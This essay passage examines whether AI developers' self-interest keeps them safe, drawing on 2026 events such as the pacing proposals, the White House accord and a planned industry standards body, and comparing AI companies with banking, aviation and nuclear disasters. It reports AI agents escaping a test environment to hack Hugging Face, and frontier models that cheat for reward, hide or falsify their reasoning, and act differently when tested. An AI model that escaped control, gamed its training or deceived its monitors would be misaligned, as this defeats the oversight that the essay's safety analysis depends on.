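The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hack. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. This looks like production pressure. Emails written before an accident are usually better evidence than explanations given afterwards, though these emails may not be a fair sample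 of what people at OpenAI were writing.

Companies have also held models back. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

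A company gives up sales when it holds back a model, so holding one back is better evidence of care than a warning. But the company may also want to use a strong model for its own research while keeping it from rivals, or a very large model may be too expensive to offer to the public. The government may have influenced the decision too, because the news about Mythos pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

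Keeping a model private mainly prevents outsiders from misusing it. It protects much less against a model that escapes human control, the danger that would ruin the developer. The agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company is again the only source, but if the claim is true, the delay is better evidence of restraint than withholding a finished model, because it postponed the dangerous capability itself.

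OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026, though many people had expected a record-breaking sale. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. This makes some sense, because public shareholders might press for quick profits. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it wasn't giving up the money. It had also just admitted to hacking other firms, which might have made its shares harder to sell.

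Anthropic went public that fall, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been the most prominent advocate of slowing AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

### The calls to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet. He said that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. In Dillon's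 terms, he treated the incident as a vulnerable near miss.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had. He did not propose halting training. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

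Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction.

These were public statements, and making them required no sacrifice. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The industry faced lawsuits and hearings, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. David Sacks, a former Trump official who advises the president on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just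 another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Karpf also thought the proposals favored Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and already used the kinds of testing and auditing that Amodei wanted the government to require of everyone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

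Seeking regulatory advantage explains Amodei's position better than his rivals' positions. A slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead would have been bad for Altman and Musk, unless they expected it to help them catch up. That motive also doesn't easily explain why more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But the petition wasn't fully independent of management. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

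If the employees are right, their companies are like the two firms in the earlier example when the risk was 15 percent. Both firms would welcome a binding rule but wouldn't stop without one. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that, in theory, the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety.

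### What came of the calls

Amodei proposed three steps in September. In November, he described some of the results in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The table compares each step with what had happened by late November.

| Proposed in September | Position by late November |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier developer | Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same |
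| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | Six companies had signed voluntary commitments, but limits on the rate of progress were still only proposals |
| Coordination with China and other authoritarian governments | The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Admitting the evaluators is the clearest case of a company doing what it said it would. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept those supervisors only because the law requires it. He also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. He argued that they would depend on the people they were checking if Anthropic's supporters paid them as much as Anthropic's staff earned, and would soon want jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of that. He thought the arrangement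 would resemble Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron, whose books the accounting firm approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Evaluators who can't penalize a company can still be useful, because they may notice something its staff missed. But a company that lets them in voluntarily can also end their access.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, and to accept outside evaluation. A committee of independent board members would review reports on these controls. Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the promises. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and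 praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The lack of penalties may reflect Trump's position more than the companies', because he opposed new AI legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called the accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered this kind of self-regulation a positive step in many ways. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued instead that only liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger, because the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. This is the externality problem, and a promise without a penalty does nothing to correct it.

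In November Amodei outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI more generally. OpenAI's chief scientist also proposed industry-wide limits on development, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. For a firm that only wants to look responsible, supporting such laws is riskier than signing the accord, because the laws would bind it if Congress passed them. But such a firm could still support them if it expected Congress not to pass them.

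Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing new AI. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its report on the launch *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These releases fit poorly with Hassabis's endorsement of a slower pace.

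Frequent releases don't prove that the calls were insincere, because Amodei had said that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. They also don't show how quickly a company's best models are improving, especially if it keeps those models to itself. But this makes the promise very hard to check from outside, because a company could have released the same models that fall whether or not it had slowed down.

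### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

On November 24 Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that the models were hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that researchers had found no technical solution. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

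Mills's sources described two main causes. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning models write out before answering, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

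Anonymous reports are hard to weigh. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Stories about models too powerful to release can also attract investors. But much of what the sources said was unflattering to their employers. They feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Hubinger had raised a similar concern under his own name in September, writing that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

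An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

The report is evidence both for and against the survival argument. The companies showed some care by not releasing the models, but the employees closest to the models didn't trust that care to last, and the companies were still training more. Some staff want to keep future frontier models permanently inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but a model that nobody can control would still be running on the developer's own computers.

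### Why people who fear disaster keep building

Yudkowsky and Soares consider several reasons why people would work on something they think might kill them. One is the race, as in Grace's argument that refusing achieves little if others will go ahead anyway. Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that it was happening with or without him, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant." He had partly made peace with the possibility that it would turn out badly, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", and fear of death does little to restrain someone who feels this way.

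Yudkowsky and Soares think the race is only part of the explanation. They suspect that people in the field have become used to risks that would horrify other engineers, and that founders are optimistic about their own solutions. They also doubt that many who talk about extinction have fully absorbed what they are saying, since someone can accept an argument that everyone may die without feeling afraid.

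This last explanation fits Altman's reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but OpenAI paused its training only after a breach that he felt "viscerally". A single case can't show that the explanation is right, and Yudkowsky and Soares are guessing at other people's states of mind. They also campaign against building such AI at all, so they have little reason to be charitable.

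Amodei instead argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes a careful company at the front of the field can make everyone's AI less dangerous. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies often then take an interest in the same practices. He also thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

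On this view, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is no reason for Anthropic to stop if the chance would be 22 percent without it. Amodei could sincerely believe this and be right, but nobody can check, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. He also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning to continue, but they can't all be right about being more careful.

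In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is close to LeCun's "you just don't build it", but the condition is harder to meet. Someone who sees a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the top of Amodei's own range, still thinks safe AI is possible, so the promise wouldn't require Anthropic to stop.

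## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Banks, BP, Boeing and nuclear operators all had disasters despite having reasons to avoid them. Their record is evidence about AI developers only if similar causes are at work in AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that they are. It argues that these companies are likely to drift toward failure however capable their models become, even if nobody is negligent or malicious.

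Barkett and colleagues start from Vaughan's work on *Challenger* and add Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. The table shows the four mechanisms they trace through these disasters and where they see each one in AI companies.

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like delay |
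| False assurance from past success | Damaged seals that had not yet caused a crash | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings that never reached the operators at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

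The evidence is strongest for weak oversight, because companies publish their policies and anyone can see who wrote them. The evidence for structural secrecy is weaker, because much of it comes from researchers who left and said their employers put products first, and people who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of the staff.

Barkett and colleagues also say that AI companies have all four mechanisms at once, while each earlier disaster mainly showed one. Boeing doesn't fit that claim, because it had a rival to catch, a chief project engineer who said he hadn't heard about the 10-second test, and employees who checked its designs on the regulator's behalf.

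Normalization of deviance also requires a norm to deviate from. NASA waived its written requirements for its seals. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI developers have few settled standards, so whatever companies usually do becomes the standard. A developer could therefore take an enormous risk without departing from industry practice.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But if the dynamics are that common, most organizations with them must avoid catastrophe. They acknowledge that their three cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

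### A test for drift

Barkett and colleagues admit they can't prove AI companies are drifting, because the full evidence appears only after a failure. The resignations and repeated changes to safety policies fit their theory, but would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. Frontier developers publish policies that describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new evidence about safety and make its limits stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow its rivals' moves and make the wording more permissive. They haven't run this test yet, but the old versions of the policies are public.

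Rivals release models so often that the test could easily mislead. Suppose they release important models at random times, about once every three weeks. Roughly half of all dates would then fall within two weeks after a release, so about five out of ten policy changes would do so by chance. A better test would be whether changes that loosen a policy follow rivals' releases more often than changes that tighten it.

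Even a clear result would not prove drift. A company that relaxes its policy after a rival's release may be trading safety for speed on purpose, like the teams in the race that Armstrong and his co-authors modeled. NASA's engineers didn't notice how far their standards had moved, but a company that lowers its standards under a policy that lets it match a rival knows it is lowering them. A binding rule on every developer would relieve the pressure on a company making that trade on purpose, but it would do less for one that sincerely believes it is as careful as ever.

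### Lessons that software companies did learn

A second comparison comes from people who think talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adapts its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars. AUC is a common score for how accurately a model classifies things. Andrew Smart, who wrote the paper with three others, works at Google.

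Kroll and colleagues list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. Several resemble the mechanisms in the table, but one is about organizations that don't want bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would lower the value of the bank's bonds, and the bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by depositors destroyed it. The banker Haldane remembered had said that nobody had a reason to run a severe test, but Silicon Valley Bank did run one and still failed, 15 years after the financial crisis.

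In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues expect that when an AI company says a person is checking its model's work, that person may similarly take the blame for failures they had little chance of catching. If so, the company has less to lose from an unsafe model.

Barkett and colleagues disagree with Kroll and colleagues about which dangers matter, but both groups find the same bad habits in AI companies, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on believing that AI could kill everyone. Their agreement is not strong evidence for it, though, because both rely on Vaughan and much of the same research on accidents.

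*Unsafe at any AUC* also gives a good example of self-interest making companies careful. Large internet companies keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. A team might promise that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure a month, known as an error budget. If the service uses up its budget, the team delays new features until it is stable again. Managers can overrule the delay, but they have agreed in advance to make that difficult.

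These companies restrain themselves because outages cost them money and happen often enough to be tallied, like unplanned shutdowns at a nuclear reactor. Nobody can run an error budget for losing control of AI, because even one such event might be too many. But a developer could set a budget for lesser events, such as agents getting out of a test environment, and commit to halting training when that budget is used up.

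Kroll and colleagues conclude that a company can bind itself when it has a longer-term business reason to do so. When safety conflicts with its interests, the commitment has to come from outside.

### Risking one's own life

If AI caused human extinction, an AI company's leaders would lose their lives as well as their money, so they have a stronger reason to be careful than any banker had.

But people do risk their lives through their own work. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded gasoline and insisted the lead was safe, poisoned himself with it. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury during his alchemy experiments.

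The weakest example is Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics whose work helped others dispute that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked and died of colon cancer, which is 39 percent more common in long-term smokers. Even if smoking causes that entire difference, the chance that it caused Fisher's cancer was only about 28 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares picked these people from centuries of science, and most inventors don't poison themselves or blow themselves up. The examples show that people are sometimes careless even when they are in danger themselves. The *Deepwater Horizon* is better evidence, because a whole crew misread a pressure test while living above the well. But Midgley and the crew thought they were safe, whereas several AI leaders say their technology might kill them.

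Some people knowingly accept a risk of death. The crew died on 2 of the space shuttle's 135 flights, or about 1.5 percent, and astronauts continued to volunteer after the second loss. An AI leader might accept the same risk for an equally exciting goal. But an astronaut risks the lives of one crew, while a 1.5 percent chance of human extinction amounts to about 120 million deaths on average.

The threat to leaders' own lives also applies only in the worst case. An AI that shut down a power grid might kill thousands of people and leave the developer's executives unharmed, so for that kind of disaster they are in much the same position as Boeing's managers.

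A few people in the field don't regard human extinction as clearly bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, imagined AI taking over and killing everyone and then asked, "is it so bad?" Fear of extinction can't restrain someone who finds it acceptable, though Yudkowsky and Soares say this attitude is much less common than indifference to the danger.

### Warning of the danger in public

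Many bankers in 2006 didn't see the crash coming, while AI leaders have talked for years about the catastrophe they might cause. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Disaster myopia works partly by making people stop thinking about a danger, and AI leaders plainly haven't stopped. Barkett and colleagues concede that the AI safety community is much more aware of its risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator was at a comparable stage.

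AI developers therefore look better than the banks at judging the odds, but this makes their decision to continue harder to excuse. Citigroup might have sold its mortgage securities if someone had convinced its managers of the danger. AI executives who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more already believe in the danger, and they have continued development anyway.

People can also get used to a known risk. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI researchers casually trading estimates of how likely doom is, and compare them with anesthesiologists. In the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades even though researchers were studying the problem. The rate seemed low compared with complications from surgery, and doctors came to see the deaths as unavoidable. After they adopted some simple monitoring standards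 in the 1980s, the death rate fell by a factor of about a hundred.

The anesthesia example is also encouraging, because a profession that had grown used to a danger greatly reduced it without a major disaster forcing the change. However, anesthesiologists could count deaths every year and see whether the new standards worked.

Public warnings also help because when an AI executive describes a danger on television, voters and governments can act on it even if the company doesn't. Boeing's test pilot recorded a "catastrophic" result in a simulator, but the public learned of it only after two crashes.

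### A young industry with few rules

NASA and Boeing had disasters despite decades of experience and detailed procedures. AI companies have less of both (OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021), so they ought to be at greater risk. Kroll and colleagues note the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", and AI has not yet had the accidents that usually produce such checklists.

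Regulators are also at a disadvantage because people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so most of the expertise is inside the companies. Barkett and colleagues think developers' lead over outsiders in assessing models grows with each year of progress. The FAA fell behind Boeing in a similar way, even though it had an office dedicated to overseeing the company.

The AI industry's youth has some benefits. Barkett and colleagues expect safety arrangements to hold up better if companies build them before competition peaks. AI companies also depend on a small number of experts who can easily find another job, and according to Kroll and colleagues, these experts do leave when they think a company isn't serious about safety. This gives AI developers a reason to be careful that BP didn't have, since its rig workers were presumably easier to replace.

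Light regulation may remove one source of false comfort, if Snow was right that traders check less when they have an official's approval. But it also makes safety depend more on developers' fear of ruin, and the older industries had disasters even when they had both that fear and inspectors.

### What an inspector can see

Engineers can measure how much of a rocket booster's rubber seal has burned away, but nobody can inspect an AI model to determine whether it will try to escape human control. Barkett and colleagues add that developers often can't tell a worrying anomaly from a model's normal behavior. This weakens the survival argument, because even a company terrified of disaster may not be able to find out how likely one is.

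In other ways AI is easier to study than an oil well. A developer can copy a model, record everything it does and run the same test thousands of times. Kroll and colleagues point out that software is easier to trace completely than many engineered products, although companies keep poor records of why they changed what the software was supposed to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a report on how its agents had combined several security flaws to get out.

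A model can pass thousands of tests and still fail often in use. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For a model that performs a million tasks a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. Tests are also weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews AI governance research that draws on nuclear power. It lists AI's opacity, control by technology companies and unclear safety goals among the special problems for regulators. Even so, it finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

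### No second attempt

LeCun's comparison with jet engines relies on people surviving failures and learning from them. After Valier's death, his apprentice developed better precautions. US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, and Boeing fixed MCAS after two crashes. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave nothing to recover, or be too hard to understand to learn from.

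This is the most serious difference, and it makes past industries look safer than AI, since most of their improvement came after accidents. But it doesn't apply to every AI disaster. CNAS (2025) warned that one large incident in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. An incident like that would be terrible, but the industry could learn from it.

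So a lot depends on whether the first AI disaster is recoverable. If recoverable disasters were nine times as likely as unrecoverable ones, there would be a 90 percent chance of getting a lesson first, but nobody knows the real ratio. Even then, the lesson would help only if companies saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Babcock & Wilcox had 18 months to learn from the incident at Davis-Besse, and the accident at Three Mile Island still happened.

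### Few companies and several states

Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make it easier for them to watch one another and agree on limits. Having so few competitors also reduces what Trout calls the winner's curse, in which the company that goes furthest in a race is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and every developer would stop if it thought the chance was above 10 percent. Each developer has a 15 percent chance of wrongly estimating that the risk is below 10 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 56 percent with five developers and 96 percent with twenty.

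The number of groups that control AI may not stay small. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts nuclear technology, which a few mostly wealthy states control, with AI, which is spread across the private sector. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training.

Even a few companies may find it hard to cooperate, because US competition law restricts agreements between rivals. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, David Sacks accused them of acting as if the law had to give way "so you can form a cartel", according to *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (nuclear-news, 2026).

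Governments are competing too. In the same report, President Trump said that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep that lead, because "Whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks like this is under production pressure itself, so it may be a poor judge of when its companies should stop. The Soviet Union, where the ministry that wanted electricity also supervised safety, may be a closer comparison than the FAA and Boeing. The FAA was too close to Boeing, but the United States was not racing another country to put the 737 MAX into service.

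Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they treat competition between states and competition between companies as the same thing, although the incentives differ. A state can't go bankrupt and doesn't have to satisfy shareholders. But it can refuse inspectors and keep its accidents secret, as the Soviet authorities did after the 1975 accident near Leningrad.

### Copying the nuclear industry

If regulators are weak and fear of ruin is unreliable, AI companies could try to police one another. In an opinion article of October 24, 2026, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj proposed that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry. He called the largest ones "hostages of one another", a phrase close to the title of Rees's book about INPO. If one company releases a dangerous model without enough safeguards, others may see it as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj still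 considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies could act sooner.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

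Some of the conditions that helped INPO are partly present in AI. The industry has survived frightening incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and another in which, Bhardwaj writes, a rogue AI hacked an Australian government healthcare website. These were much less serious than a reactor meltdown, but they were enough to get rivals talking to each other. Leading developers also build similar models, and staff move between companies, so people from one company could probably judge another's work.

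AI developers have a weaker sense of shared fate than nuclear utilities did. Utilities barely competed, but an AI company might win a rival's customers after an accident if the public blamed only the rival. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation, but this creates a collective action problem, because each company bears only part of the damage its own carelessness could do.

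AI companies also have far more to lose than utilities did by sharing what they know. A developer that explains how it makes a model controllable may also be showing its competitors how to make one useful.

The clearest difference is that no one in AI can punish a company for ignoring its peers. Peach Bottom's owner resisted INPO's criticism for years, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant. The three companies modeled their planned authority on FINRA, which polices US brokerage firms. But FINRA works under a federal regulator, brokers need its approval to do business with the public, and it can fine or expel them. The AI companies intend to do without government oversight, and Stan reports that nobody has said what enforcement powers their authority would have.

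Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted an AI safety body with federal backing. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards first. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the first round of assessments, and the membership rules are undecided.

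Every US nuclear operator joined INPO. If the public blames all AI companies for the worst one's mistakes, a similar authority for AI that leaves out some large developers can't protect its members. Those developers would have a reason to stay out, because joining would slow them down. Most new reactor startups have stayed out of INPO, and Scott Morris, a nuclear consultant, said in Futurism that this is because "they're trying to make money".

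Trout suggests a law that would supply some of the missing pressure by requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialized insurer, preferably one they owned together. Each company would lose money when another was careless, so each would have a reason to inspect the others. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action. The insurer would also have to set prices for disasters that have never happened, which AIG did badly in the mortgage market.

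### From self-interest to red lines

If fear of ruin doesn't reliably make AI developers careful, a red line might not either. The banks, BP, Boeing and the nuclear operators all had regulators or answered directly to a state. Their disasters are evidence against relying on self-interest, but outside control also failed to prevent them.

Before several of these disasters, operators broke rules that closely resembled red lines. BP drilled without the safety margin that federal rules required, Chernobyl's operators ran the reactor with too few control rods in it, and the staff at Three Mile Island left open a valve that they were required to close. The rules set clear numerical limits, but nobody enforced them in time.

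Boeing had the opposite problem. The FAA's draft review found no violations in how the company had certified MCAS, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules might have changed nothing.

Outside control has also worked. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery fires, before anyone had died. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom because its operators were sleeping on duty, though no accident had resulted. Texas made small oil producers plug more of their wells. In each case, someone outside the company could see the problem and could make it expensive or impossible to continue. We can't know whether a 787 would otherwise have crashed. Official inquiries rarely examine rules that prevented disasters, so a study of disasters will make regulation look less effective than it is, and the same is true of fear of ruin.

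Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding rules is enough, because organizations can drift into danger while following every procedure. They want outside evaluators whose access and funding don't depend on developers, and an investigator that publishes its findings in full, like the one for US air accidents. They also want companies to release models in stages and prove that each stage was safe before starting the next. At NASA, by the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers instead had to prove that flying was unsafe.

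The White House accord of September 2026 has few of these features. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, asks who will police companies that have promised to police themselves. A treaty could have the same weakness. If governments agreed to ban any AI that people can't shut down but let each developer certify its own models, they would recreate the arrangement between Boeing and the FAA.

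A red line does have one advantage over a company's own limits, because the company can't move it. NASA waived its requirements for the seals, and Lehman raised its risk limits after exceeding them. People who drift compare each new step with the one before it, and a red line gives them something fixed to compare it with. That advantage depends on who can grant exceptions, and a government that wants its companies to win a race would often be tempted to grant them.

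Inspectors would also need a way to tell when a developer had broken an agreement. They could have weighed BP's drilling mud, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether people could shut down an AI that resisted. An enforceable agreement might therefore have to limit something easier to observe, such as how much computing power a developer uses to train a model.
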